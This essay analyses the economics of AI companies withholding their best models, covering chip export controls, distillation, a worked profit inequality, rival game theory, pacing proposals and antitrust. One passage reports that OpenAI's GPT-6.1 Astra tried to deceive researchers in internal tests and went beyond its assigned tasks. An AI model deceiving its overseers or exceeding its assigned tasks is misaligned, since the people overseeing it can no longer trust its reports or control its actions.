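Another American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting advanced chips in data centers abroad, and the rule should stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, and less than half the computing power of DeepSeek's V3 cluster, which had about 32 million TPP.

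The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. But it abolished the only standing US export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government can still restrict a particular model, as its June order against Anthropic showed.

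### What the chip controls delayed

The controls have left China short of computing power. Huawei plans to release its Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, and Bernstein's analysts expect it to roughly match the computing power of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so the lag by that measure is more than three years. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the think tank IFP, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would have shrunk the American lead, leaving the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. Few H200s have reached the mainland, so much of the lead probably remains.

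Yet although China is years behind in chips, its models trail American ones by only about seven months on average. This is partly because of engineering like DeepSeek's and partly because Chinese labs smuggled chips, rented them abroad and distilled American models. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), expects chip restrictions to give American companies "a handful of years" and argues that countries that are cut off will decide to build technology without American input.

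The evidence for that argument is mixed. China adopted its plan to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, well before the controls, so they did not create that ambition, but they did give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, said the restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market for AI data-center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

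### How AI models compare

A weakened AI model differs from each of these products in ways that matter to the seller.

| | Weapons | Encryption software | Chips | AI model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a weaker version | Over $1 billion for the F-20 | Very little | A new design, and unsold stock after a ban | Little for a filter; more for a smaller model |
| Can the seller change or withdraw it? | Hardly, except by cutting off spare parts | Only if users update | No | Yes, at once |
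| What can a rival copy? | The design, slowly | Nothing secret | Little without an advanced factory | Its outputs, by the million |
| How far behind were substitutes? | Often a decade or more | Months to a few years | About three years | About seven months |

The F-20's failure is a poor guide to the financial risk of offering a weakened AI model. Northrop had to spend more than a billion dollars before it knew whether anyone wanted the aircraft. An AI company can make a weaker version by putting filters on a model it already has, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The company can loosen the filters the same day if customers dislike them.

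The encryption case also applies less to a model that stays on the company's servers. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June, but nobody could switch off export-grade encryption on millions of servers. The same danger arises if a company publishes the weights of a weakened model or weakens a security feature that other software relies on.

The precedents are most misleading about copying, because they make a weaker version look safer than it is. Someone who bought an H20 got computing power but did not learn how to make an H100, whereas a distiller that buys access to a weaker model gets training data for building its own. Soviet export aircraft are a closer precedent because an enemy learned something about the originals from them, but an engineer who takes apart a MiG-23 still needs a factory and years of testing to use what he finds.

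DeepSeek's experience with the H800 does apply to weakened AI models. The US government restricted one measurable property of the chip, its link speed, and DeepSeek made up for the loss through skilled programming. Hiding a model's reasoning has the same weakness, since rivals can make up part of the loss with reinforcement learning. A company that weakens its public model should expect its rivals to work hardest on replacing whatever it removed.

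Foreign substitutes set a limit on how weak the public model can be. Suppose the public version is as good as the company's best internal model was H months ago. With the earlier formula, a follower trails the internal model by L + dH months, where d measures its dependence on the public model. The public version then stays ahead of the follower only as long as H is less than L + dH, or equivalently:

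H < L / (1 − d)

If L is seven months, a follower that learns nothing from the public model (d = 0) overtakes that model once the gap exceeds seven months. If d is 0.5, the gap can reach 14 months before this happens. Beyond that point, customers who care only about capability can choose the follower's stronger model, as Singapore could choose a real F-16 over the weakened export version.

Customers also care about price, reliability and trust, and some can't use Chinese models for legal or security reasons. Nvidia kept its Chinese customers even when local chips had more raw power than the H20, because those customers' programs depended on CUDA. AI companies have less of this protection, because software that sends text to one model can usually send it to another after modest changes. A customer still has to test whether the new model works well enough.

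A company that loses customers this way could try to win them back by releasing its full model, as the United States did in Taiwan with the F-16, but in days instead of years. A better product offered late may still fail if the buyer's government has decided to support its own industry. When the US government approved the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, the Chinese government left most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

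## What a company gives up by not selling its best model

A company that withholds its best model loses the sales it would have made from that model. It may also lose customers who want something better than the older model it still sells. In return, it slows its rivals and keeps some computing power for its own work. Outsiders don't know most of these amounts, but writing the comparison as an inequality shows which ones matter most.

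### The inequality

Suppose a company has finished a model and can either release it now or hold it back for H months while it keeps selling its next-best model. Measured in profit, the hold pays if

V × dH + K × H + F × H > E × H + C + A

The costs are on the right. E is the extra profit per month the new model would bring in over the next-best one. E is much smaller than the new model's total sales, because most buyers would otherwise pay for the older model. C is the profit lost when existing customers leave for a competitor while the company holds the new model back. A is the loss after release because the model has aged. Businesses take months to test a new model and move their software to it, so a model released late reaches its peak sales when it is closer to being obsolete.

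On the left, dH is the extra delay to a follower, as in the earlier formula, and V is the value to the company of each month of that delay. K is the monthly value of the computing power that the hold frees, and F is the monthly value of the staff time that a release would have taken.

Computing power is easy to count twice. E is a profit, so it is already net of the cost of the chips that would have served customers. K should therefore include only what those chips are worth in research beyond that cost. The new model's own contribution to research doesn't belong in the inequality, however large it is, because the company can use the model internally while also selling it.

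### A worked example

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, which means about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the direct cost of serving customers.

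The imaginary company in this example has sales of $6 billion a month and a gross margin of 45%, and it is considering not selling its best model for three months. All the other inputs are invented.

| Term | Illustrative assumption | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales (E × H) | The new model would add 10% to revenue, or $270 million a month in profit | −$810 million |
| Lost customers (C) | 2% of revenue moves to competitors in each month of the hold and stays away for a year | −$1,944 million |
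| Ageing (A) | Profit is $90 million a month lower for six months after the release | −$540 million |
| Rival's delay (V × dH) | With d at 0.5, the follower loses 1.5 months, each worth $500 million | +$750 million |
| Computing power (K × H) | The hold frees $330 million of computing a month, worth 1.5 times its cost in research | +$495 million |
| Staff time (F × H) | $50 million a month | +$150 million |
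| Total | | −$1,899 million |

Keeping the model internal loses the company about $1.9 billion. Changing one input at a time shows how far each would have to move for the company to break even.

| Input | In the example | At break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost to competitors per month of the hold | 2% | About 0.05% |
| Value of each month of delay to the follower | $500 million | About $1.8 billion |
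| Follower's dependence on the public model (d) | 0.5 | About 1.8 |
| Value of a dollar of computing moved to research | $1.50 | About $3.40 |

The hold loses money because customers leave. If none left, it would come out $45 million ahead. Departures are so costly because a customer who leaves during one month takes away a year of profit, while most of the other effects end with the hold. Raising d can't make the hold profitable unless the follower's losses compound from one generation of models to the next, because d otherwise can't exceed 1. A longer hold increases the loss, to about $3.3 billion at six months, even if the ageing term stays the same.

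The steady 2% is the least realistic assumption in the table. Customers have little reason to leave while the company's older model is still the best they can buy, but they may leave quickly once a competitor offers something clearly better. A market leader could therefore hold a model back for a few months at little cost, while doing the same could be very expensive for a company in second place.

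### What Anthropic's sales suggest

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published what share of its revenue comes from its top model, but Anthropic's second quarter gives rough evidence. The public could buy a model of the Mythos Preview class for only three days of that quarter, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and then had to shut off Fable 5. Revenue still grew by about 144%.

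Fable 5 was on sale from the first day of the third quarter, and growth slowed to 47%. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase also shrank, from roughly $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mostly to how Anthropic's models compared with the competition. Users disliked several versions of Opus, the model below Fable, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Fable also had problems over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. Astra came out on 3 September, so it can explain only the last four weeks of the quarter, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

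Two quarters of data are too few to isolate the effect of one model, especially when demand for AI was growing this fast. But they fit the idea that a company's sales depend more on whether its public models beat its competitors' than on whether it sells its best model.

The limited price evidence supports the same conclusion. In the programming test Shao reported, Gemini 3.8 Flash did as well as Claude Opus 5 at a fifth of the cost per task. Buyers with that kind of work have no reason to pay for a top model. E is therefore close to zero for them and larger for customers whose tasks only the strongest model can do.

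Anthropic's accounts also help estimate the gains from withholding a model. Between the second and third quarters, price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth. Nolan thinks these reductions may reflect competitors' price cuts. If so, the effect of all competitors together was $200 million a month, well below the $500 million in the example for delaying a single follower. That excludes customers who left altogether, however, and a follower selling a copied model very cheaply could force larger cuts. AI companies try to earn back the billions they invest in training through subscriptions and API fees, as Just Security notes, and that works only while others can't offer the same capability.

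Computing power may be worth more than the example assumes. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to short-term commitments for computing power, which cost significantly more than its long contracts, along with $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. A company in this position serves extra customers on its most expensive capacity, so it earns less on those sales than its average margin implies and gives up less by holding a model back. This effect should fade as Anthropic's cheaper long-term capacity comes into use.

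### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI accepted a loss of this kind in September 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond the tasks they assigned, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

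OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Observers expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in doing tasks without human help, which is a large part of why businesses buy AI agents. But OpenAI's customers could still buy a very recent model. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old when OpenAI made the decision, and OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before.

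The company also soon announced a replacement, in November's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, or $3.3 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 10% to that, as in the worked example, OpenAI gave up about $330 million in revenue for each month that customers waited. They probably waited between a few weeks and two months.

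OpenAI's sales stalled around then. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing". Not selling its best model may have contributed, but so may price cuts or competition from Anthropic, and no published figures show how much each mattered.

Release schedules also show how quickly models age. OpenAI planned successive versions of Astra about a month apart. Anthropic waited 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, then 69 days before Fable 5.2. A company on such a schedule that holds a model back for three months will probably have finished a better one by then. It can then skip the first model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, or sell each model one version late. Selling one version late turns a single hold into a permanent public-internal gap,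 so the company is always selling an older product.

### The argument that companies will keep more for themselves

The worked example treats research as one use of computing power among several, but if AI makes research much faster, its value could outweigh every other term in the inequality. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, made this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. It argues that a company that could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions would advance so fast that revenue from selling its models "may quickly pale" beside the gains from using them.

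A company may also have a competitive reason to keep its best model internal. The first company to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI generally smarter than humans, might get a lead that others could never close. If so, it would make sense to deny competitors access to its models along the way.

This argument explains why a company would use its best model internally, but not, on its own, why it would stop selling the model. Keeping the model exclusive is worthwhile only if serving customers takes chips or staff that research needs, or if rivals gain too much from access. Stix and colleagues explicitly give the second reason, and chip shortages could create the first.

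The claim that the winner takes all rests partly on the *International AI Safety Report*, which points out that a model costs a great deal to train but only a few cents per query to run, so a leader can quickly capture a large market. But a company wins this way by selling to as many people as possible, so the claim supports withholding the model only if the winner's gains come from the research itself.

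Stix and colleagues cite two OpenAI models as evidence that companies already hold models back for long periods. OpenAI had internal access to GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues attribute to caution. An Anthropic employee also said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that companies can keep a model to themselves for a long time when few others have anything similar. They are weaker evidence about the much more crowded market of 2026.

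Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, updated the argument on 2 December 2026 in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. He expects the drawbacks of releasing a company's best model to grow sharply while the benefits shrink. A release slows the effort to build the next model because staff have to do work that doesn't help the company's own research. They have to build filters and user interfaces, secure the model on partners' cloud services, and deal with lawyers and publicity. They also have to train the model in skills that customers want but researchers don't need, such as designing PowerPoint slides.

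He also thinks releases may become unpopular. If each new model visibly replaces another group of workers, companies may fear a backlash from the public or the government and decide that the same research would attract less attention if they kept it internal. A company that expects to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would also expect to earn far more by getting there first than by selling a little more access to current models.

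If progress accelerated, the capability gap between internal and public models would grow even if companies held models back no longer than before. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, the AI evaluator METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. At that speed, a model held for three months is ahead of the public one by as much as 5.7 months of progress at the old pace.

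### How far research already depends on the models

Some of the conditions for Patel's forecast are in place. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. 晓静 reports that OpenAI's research organization now gets about eight days of work from AI agents for each day of human work, up from 0.7 in May 2025. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", or having models build their successors. He says the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it didn't.

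The computing power involved is still modest. AI-driven research took about 12% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Internal use of Claude took about 15% of all the company's computing power in September, according to 晓静, who cites a letter to investors by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness.

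Aschenbrenner also wrote that employees at the leading AI companies were doubling their use of tokens about every month. If Anthropic's total computing power and the amount needed per token stayed the same, internal use would grow from 15% of the total to 30% in October, 60% in November and more than the company has in December. Internal use can't keep growing that fast unless each token takes less computing power or the company gets many more chips. If growth comes close to that rate, the company will have to choose between its researchers and its customers, and the argument for exclusive use depends on that kind of shortage.

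Patel's point about release work is weaker, because the agents that speed up research can also write filters, build interfaces and prepare documents. In the worked example, staff time contributes only $150 million of the $1,395 million in gains, so holding the model back would not be profitable even if that contribution tripled. His point about public hostility may be stronger, but a company that kept powerful models secret could provoke even more hostility if the public found out.

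### Revenue to pay for the computing

The main objection to keeping the best model internal is that customers have so far provided much of the money that research on this scale needs. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*. Investors have put $141 billion into the company, and by Mowshowitz's count it still had $131 billion on hand in October.

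Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, or 16% of the commitments.

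OpenAI has even less room to give up sales. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Any profit the company forgoes by holding back a model adds to what it must raise from investors.

Anthropic could operate for a time without revenue, though. Its $146.6 billion would cover about 25 months of operating expenses at the third quarter's level. If its managers believed that AI would take over most research within two years, they could in principle stop selling and use all their computing chips for that effort. The risk would be enormous, because many payments will rise as new data centers open, lenders might withdraw credit from a company without customers, and a research program that took four years instead of two would run out of money halfway.

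Shareholders might also object. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives them more legal room to give up profit for safety, but they would find it harder to justify withholding a model on that basis if the only purpose were to beat competitors.

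A company can keep its newest model for research and sell the previous one, or a smaller model distilled from the newest. In the worked example, the company would still collect the $6 billion a month it earns from its existing models, less what it loses to competitors. The need for revenue therefore does little to limit the gap between its best internal model and the models it sells, until the gap is so wide that customers find something better elsewhere. How soon that happens depends on what competitors sell.

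Aschenbrenner's letter, which Patel cites, supports both sides. Aschenbrenner forecasts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November, with superintelligence in 2028. He concedes that the curve behind the automation forecast is "a hypothesis, not a fit", according to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). But he expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualized revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, compared with $81 billion for Anthropic alone in October 2026. He says they could get there if 50,000 businesses each spent about $20 million a year on Claude. Businesses are unlikely to pay that much for a model far behind the best.

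Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in this forecast because Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding. The stake has risen about 14.8-fold since early 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that the fund as a whole lost 65% after fees in the third quarter. Most institutional investors expect much less of Anthropic than he does, with annualized revenue between $120 billion and $200 billion by the end of 2027.

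If Aschenbrenner is right about both research and sales, withholding becomes both more valuable and more expensive. Annual revenue of $1 trillion is about $83 billion a month, so a three-month hold that reduced revenue by 10% would cost the two companies $25 billion, not counting customers who left for good. Patel's prediction holds only if the value of exclusive research grows faster than that cost. This is most likely if the companies become so short of chips that each new customer visibly delays the next model.

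## Why one company's restraint depends on its competitors

Holding a model back stops delaying followers once any competitor sells an equally good one. If Google is the only company selling one, Anthropic could hold its own model back for a year instead of six months without adding any delay, but Google would delay followers by a month if it held its model back for a month.

Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with the example of a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so building the others higher does no good. A citizen who builds a low wall only saves some labor, but an AI company that sells its strongest model while others hold back can take their customers.

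### Two companies and two choices

The earlier worked example put the cost of a three-month hold at $1,899 million for a company with sales of $6 billion a month. It credited the company with $750 million for delaying a follower, even while competitors were taking its customers. If one of those competitors sells an equally good model, the follower loses no time. Without the $750 million credit, the hold costs $2,649 million.

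Suppose two identical companies, A and B, have equally good new models, and every customer who leaves one goes to the other. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to sell its model or keep it internal for three months. The table shows the change in each company's profit, in millions of dollars, compared with what it would earn if both sold.

| | B holds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
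| A holds | A +45, B +45 | A −2,649, B +1,944 |
| A sells | A +1,944, B −2,649 | A 0, B 0 |

If B holds, A earns $1,944 million by selling and $45 million by holding. If B sells, A loses $2,649 million by holding and nothing by selling. Selling is therefore better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither company could do better by changing its own choice alone, is for both to sell. Each would have been $45 million better off if both had held, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

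The dilemma arises because customers switch. If nobody switched, a company that sold while the other held would only lose its $45 million, so both holding would be an equilibrium. Both selling would still be one too, because holding alone would still cost $705 million. Each company would then hold if it trusted the other to do the same. When customers do switch, trust isn't enough, and both companies would hold only if each month of delay to the follower were worth about $1.8 billion to each of them instead of $500 million.

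Restraint is harder to sustain as the number of leading companies grows. If each of five leaders independently had a 90% chance of keeping its strongest models internal, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%.

### When one company is far ahead

A company that finishes its model some months before a competitor can match it doesn't need that competitor's cooperation to keep the model internal, as long as its customers stay until the competitor launches.

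| A's lead over B | Result for A of a three-month hold |
|---|---|
| None | −$2,649 million |
| One month | −$1,751 million |
| Two months | −$853 million |
| Three months or more | +$45 million |

In this example, withholding the model benefits the company only if its lead lasts almost as long as the hold. Anthropic probably had a long enough lead with Mythos Preview, which it withheld in April 2026 over concerns about misuse. It expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to match the model.

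### When the choice comes round again

Companies A and B face the same decision with every new model, so each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Suppose each promises to hold back its models as long as the other does, and to sell every later model immediately if either breaks the promise. Breaking the promise earns a company $1,944 million once, while keeping it earns $45 million per model. The promise is worth keeping only if each company values earnings from the next model at 97.7% or more of equal earnings from the current one.

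The remaining 2.3% has to cover both impatience and the chance that the rivalry changes before the next model, for example because one company pulls ahead. That is a small margin in an industry that releases a new frontier model every few months. But the result is sensitive to the value of delay. If each month of delay were worth $1 billion instead of $500 million, the joint gain would rise to $795 million and the threshold would fall to about 59%. Two companies could then plausibly keep each other from releasing their strongest models.

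Companies that agreed to keep their strongest models internal would notice if a competitor broke the agreement, since nobody can secretly sell a model to the general public. They would have more trouble knowing whether a competitor had a model to withhold, so a company could take credit for holding back a model it had failed to build. When Google didn't release Gemini 3.5 Pro over the summer, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the results were disappointing or Google was choosing to hold the model back.

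### When anyone can download a comparable model

If an open-weight model is as good as the ones A and B are withholding, the follower loses no time whether they withhold or sell. If both withhold, each company then loses $705 million, even if no customer leaves for the open model. Selling is therefore the better choice for both, however much they trust each other. A later agreement can't undo this, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them.

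Open models are strong enough to matter, but American companies still have something to withhold. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 three days later. The investor Tunguz, who listed both releases, noted that open models had never taken a clear lead over closed ones.

The US government says Moonshot copied Fable 5 to build K3. If so, one company's sales undid every other company's restraint. But the timing suggests Fable 5 played a smaller role. It had been on public sale for only about 18 days when K3 came out, so Moonshot had little time to train on its answers, though it could have used older Claude models for longer.

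Whatever K3's origins, a lab that publishes its weights passes its gains on to every other lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the Californian company Thinking Machines first trained its Inkling model independently, then used synthetic data from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. The paper describes capability passing from American frontier models to Chinese labs, allegedly without permission, and then legally to Western companies through open weights. If so, a follower can learn from an American model without using it directly.

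Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks an open-weight model will inevitably reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos soon, though probably less evenly across tasks. If he is right, even a perfect agreement among American companies to withhold models of that class would lose its value once such an open-weight model was released, and the companies don't control when that happens.

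### Sharing warnings about distillers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cooperated on a much easier problem, detecting distillation attempts. In April 2026 they were sharing information to do this, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Urwin's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (2026).

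Sharing warnings about distillers helps protect the companies with the weakest defenses. If Anthropic closes a distiller's accounts and tells OpenAI how it detected them, OpenAI can look for the same signs. Neither company gives up sales to honest customers, so neither faces the temptation in the payoff table. The legal risk is also fairly low. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that competition law shouldn't block properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats, and warnings about distillers are similar. However, a mistaken warning could lead several companies to cut off an innocent customer at once.

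The copying continued despite this information sharing. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude started about two weeks after the April report, and OpenAI discovered a large campaign against its own models in July. Shared information may have helped with some of those discoveries, but the companies haven't said how many. The arrangement also does nothing about sellers who don't take part, or about open models, whose developers have no accounts to watch.

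### Rules that apply to every leader

A government could make holding worthwhile by penalizing early release. In the two-company example, a fine above $1,899 million would make holding A's best choice if its competitor also held. A fine above $2,649 million would make holding A's best choice whatever the competitor did. With a fine between those amounts, each company would do best by matching the other, so they would still have to trust each other to hold.

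The rule would have to cover every leading company. The US order of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic's models, so Anthropic had to hold back while its competitors could keep selling. An American rule also can't bind Chinese companies. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that a proposed AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

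Sacks's objection is stronger against long delays than against short ones. Under the earlier formula, if a follower is seven months behind and half dependent on public American models, American companies could jointly hold back their new models for up to 14 months before the follower's model overtook the ones on sale. A rule imposing a three-month hold would leave American companies with the best public models, though they could still lose some sales to cheaper Chinese products that are good enough.

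Governments can also limit who may buy a model instead of delaying its sale to everyone. A ban on sales to Chinese companies costs each American seller far less than withholding the model from all customers, so each has less reason to cheat. But followers already use resellers and false identities to get around Anthropic's own ban, and a government ban would face the same problem.

Penalties on distillers would avoid some of this dependence on competitors, because they would protect all the leading companies without requiring any of them to stop selling their models. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because anyone who can read a model's output can turn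 it into training data. Sanctions also require good evidence of who ran a distillation campaign, and the US government has published little.

### Pacing the frontier together

Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down. Dario Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies needed more time to make each model safe before building a stronger one. His plan depends on competitors in the same way, though he did not propose a pact against distillation.

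The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some forms of this agreement to need government support because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

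OpenAI's Sam Altman soon said his company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This was the easiest step to match, since a company can admit evaluators without losing customers to a competitor that refuses. The second step is more like the game in the table. A market-leading developer quoted in Lawfare said it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a conditional promise can work only if each company can check what the others are doing, which is why Amodei puts the evaluators first.

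A slowdown would also increase the leaders' worry about copying. If they progressed at half speed for a year while a follower seven months behind kept its old pace, their lead would shrink to one month. Amodei believes coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. That seems to require the followers to slow down as well, either by agreement or because they lose access to the models they learn from.

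### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is a mutual promise to limit what they sell. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the act, alleging an agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case rests on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paying subscribers.

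The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts suggesting an actual agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Amodei's request for a waiver arguably counts against the plaintiffs, since someone who asks permission to coordinate presumably hasn't yet done so. Altman's remark is more ambiguous, since it could mean that OpenAI would slow down independently, which is lawful, or that it would coordinate without legal protection.

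Few outside commentators favor a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' bid for one "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning it would protect them from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the bid a ruse and would structure the safety talks differently. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks an exemption is less necessary than the companies suggest and points to existing legal routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

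The Lawfare article takes the companies' difficulty more seriously. It argues that legal uncertainty discourages AI companies from working together on safety, whether or not the legal danger is real, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection. This is compatible with Miller's view if the companies cooperate by sharing research or test methods. A coordinated pause is much harder to fit within existing law because it limits what the companies produce.

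A pact to withhold finished models from the public would be even harder to defend. Companies that pause for safety can argue that customers benefit from safer products, but those that withhold models to keep rivals from learning would be denying customers a better product mainly to protect their own lead. Any company may still decide independently to withhold a model, including after watching what its competitors do. Based on the payoff table, few seem likely to do so unless they are far ahead.

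### China's plans to restrict its own models

Chinese officials have considered withholding models too. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed making theft of AI technology an offense under national security law. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

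The proposal that followed on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Exporters had to register certain transfers from that day, while public consultation ran until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A large model falls under the controls if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) takes these thresholds from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data".

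Under the parameter test alone, the developer of a successor as large as Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8 would need clearance to publish its weights. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so K3 stays available. Clearance may not be hard to get. The same account announced within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release open models and license them abroad. Z.ai also published its GLM-5.3 weights that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

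The draft does not cover access through an API. According to the ministry's explanation, published in Yicai's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026), it applies only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts as a transfer, but answering that customer's requests from a server does not. Chinese companies can therefore keep selling API access abroad, and foreign rivals can keep collecting their models' answers. Since distillation uses those answers, the exemption suggests that Beijing's aim is not to prevent it.

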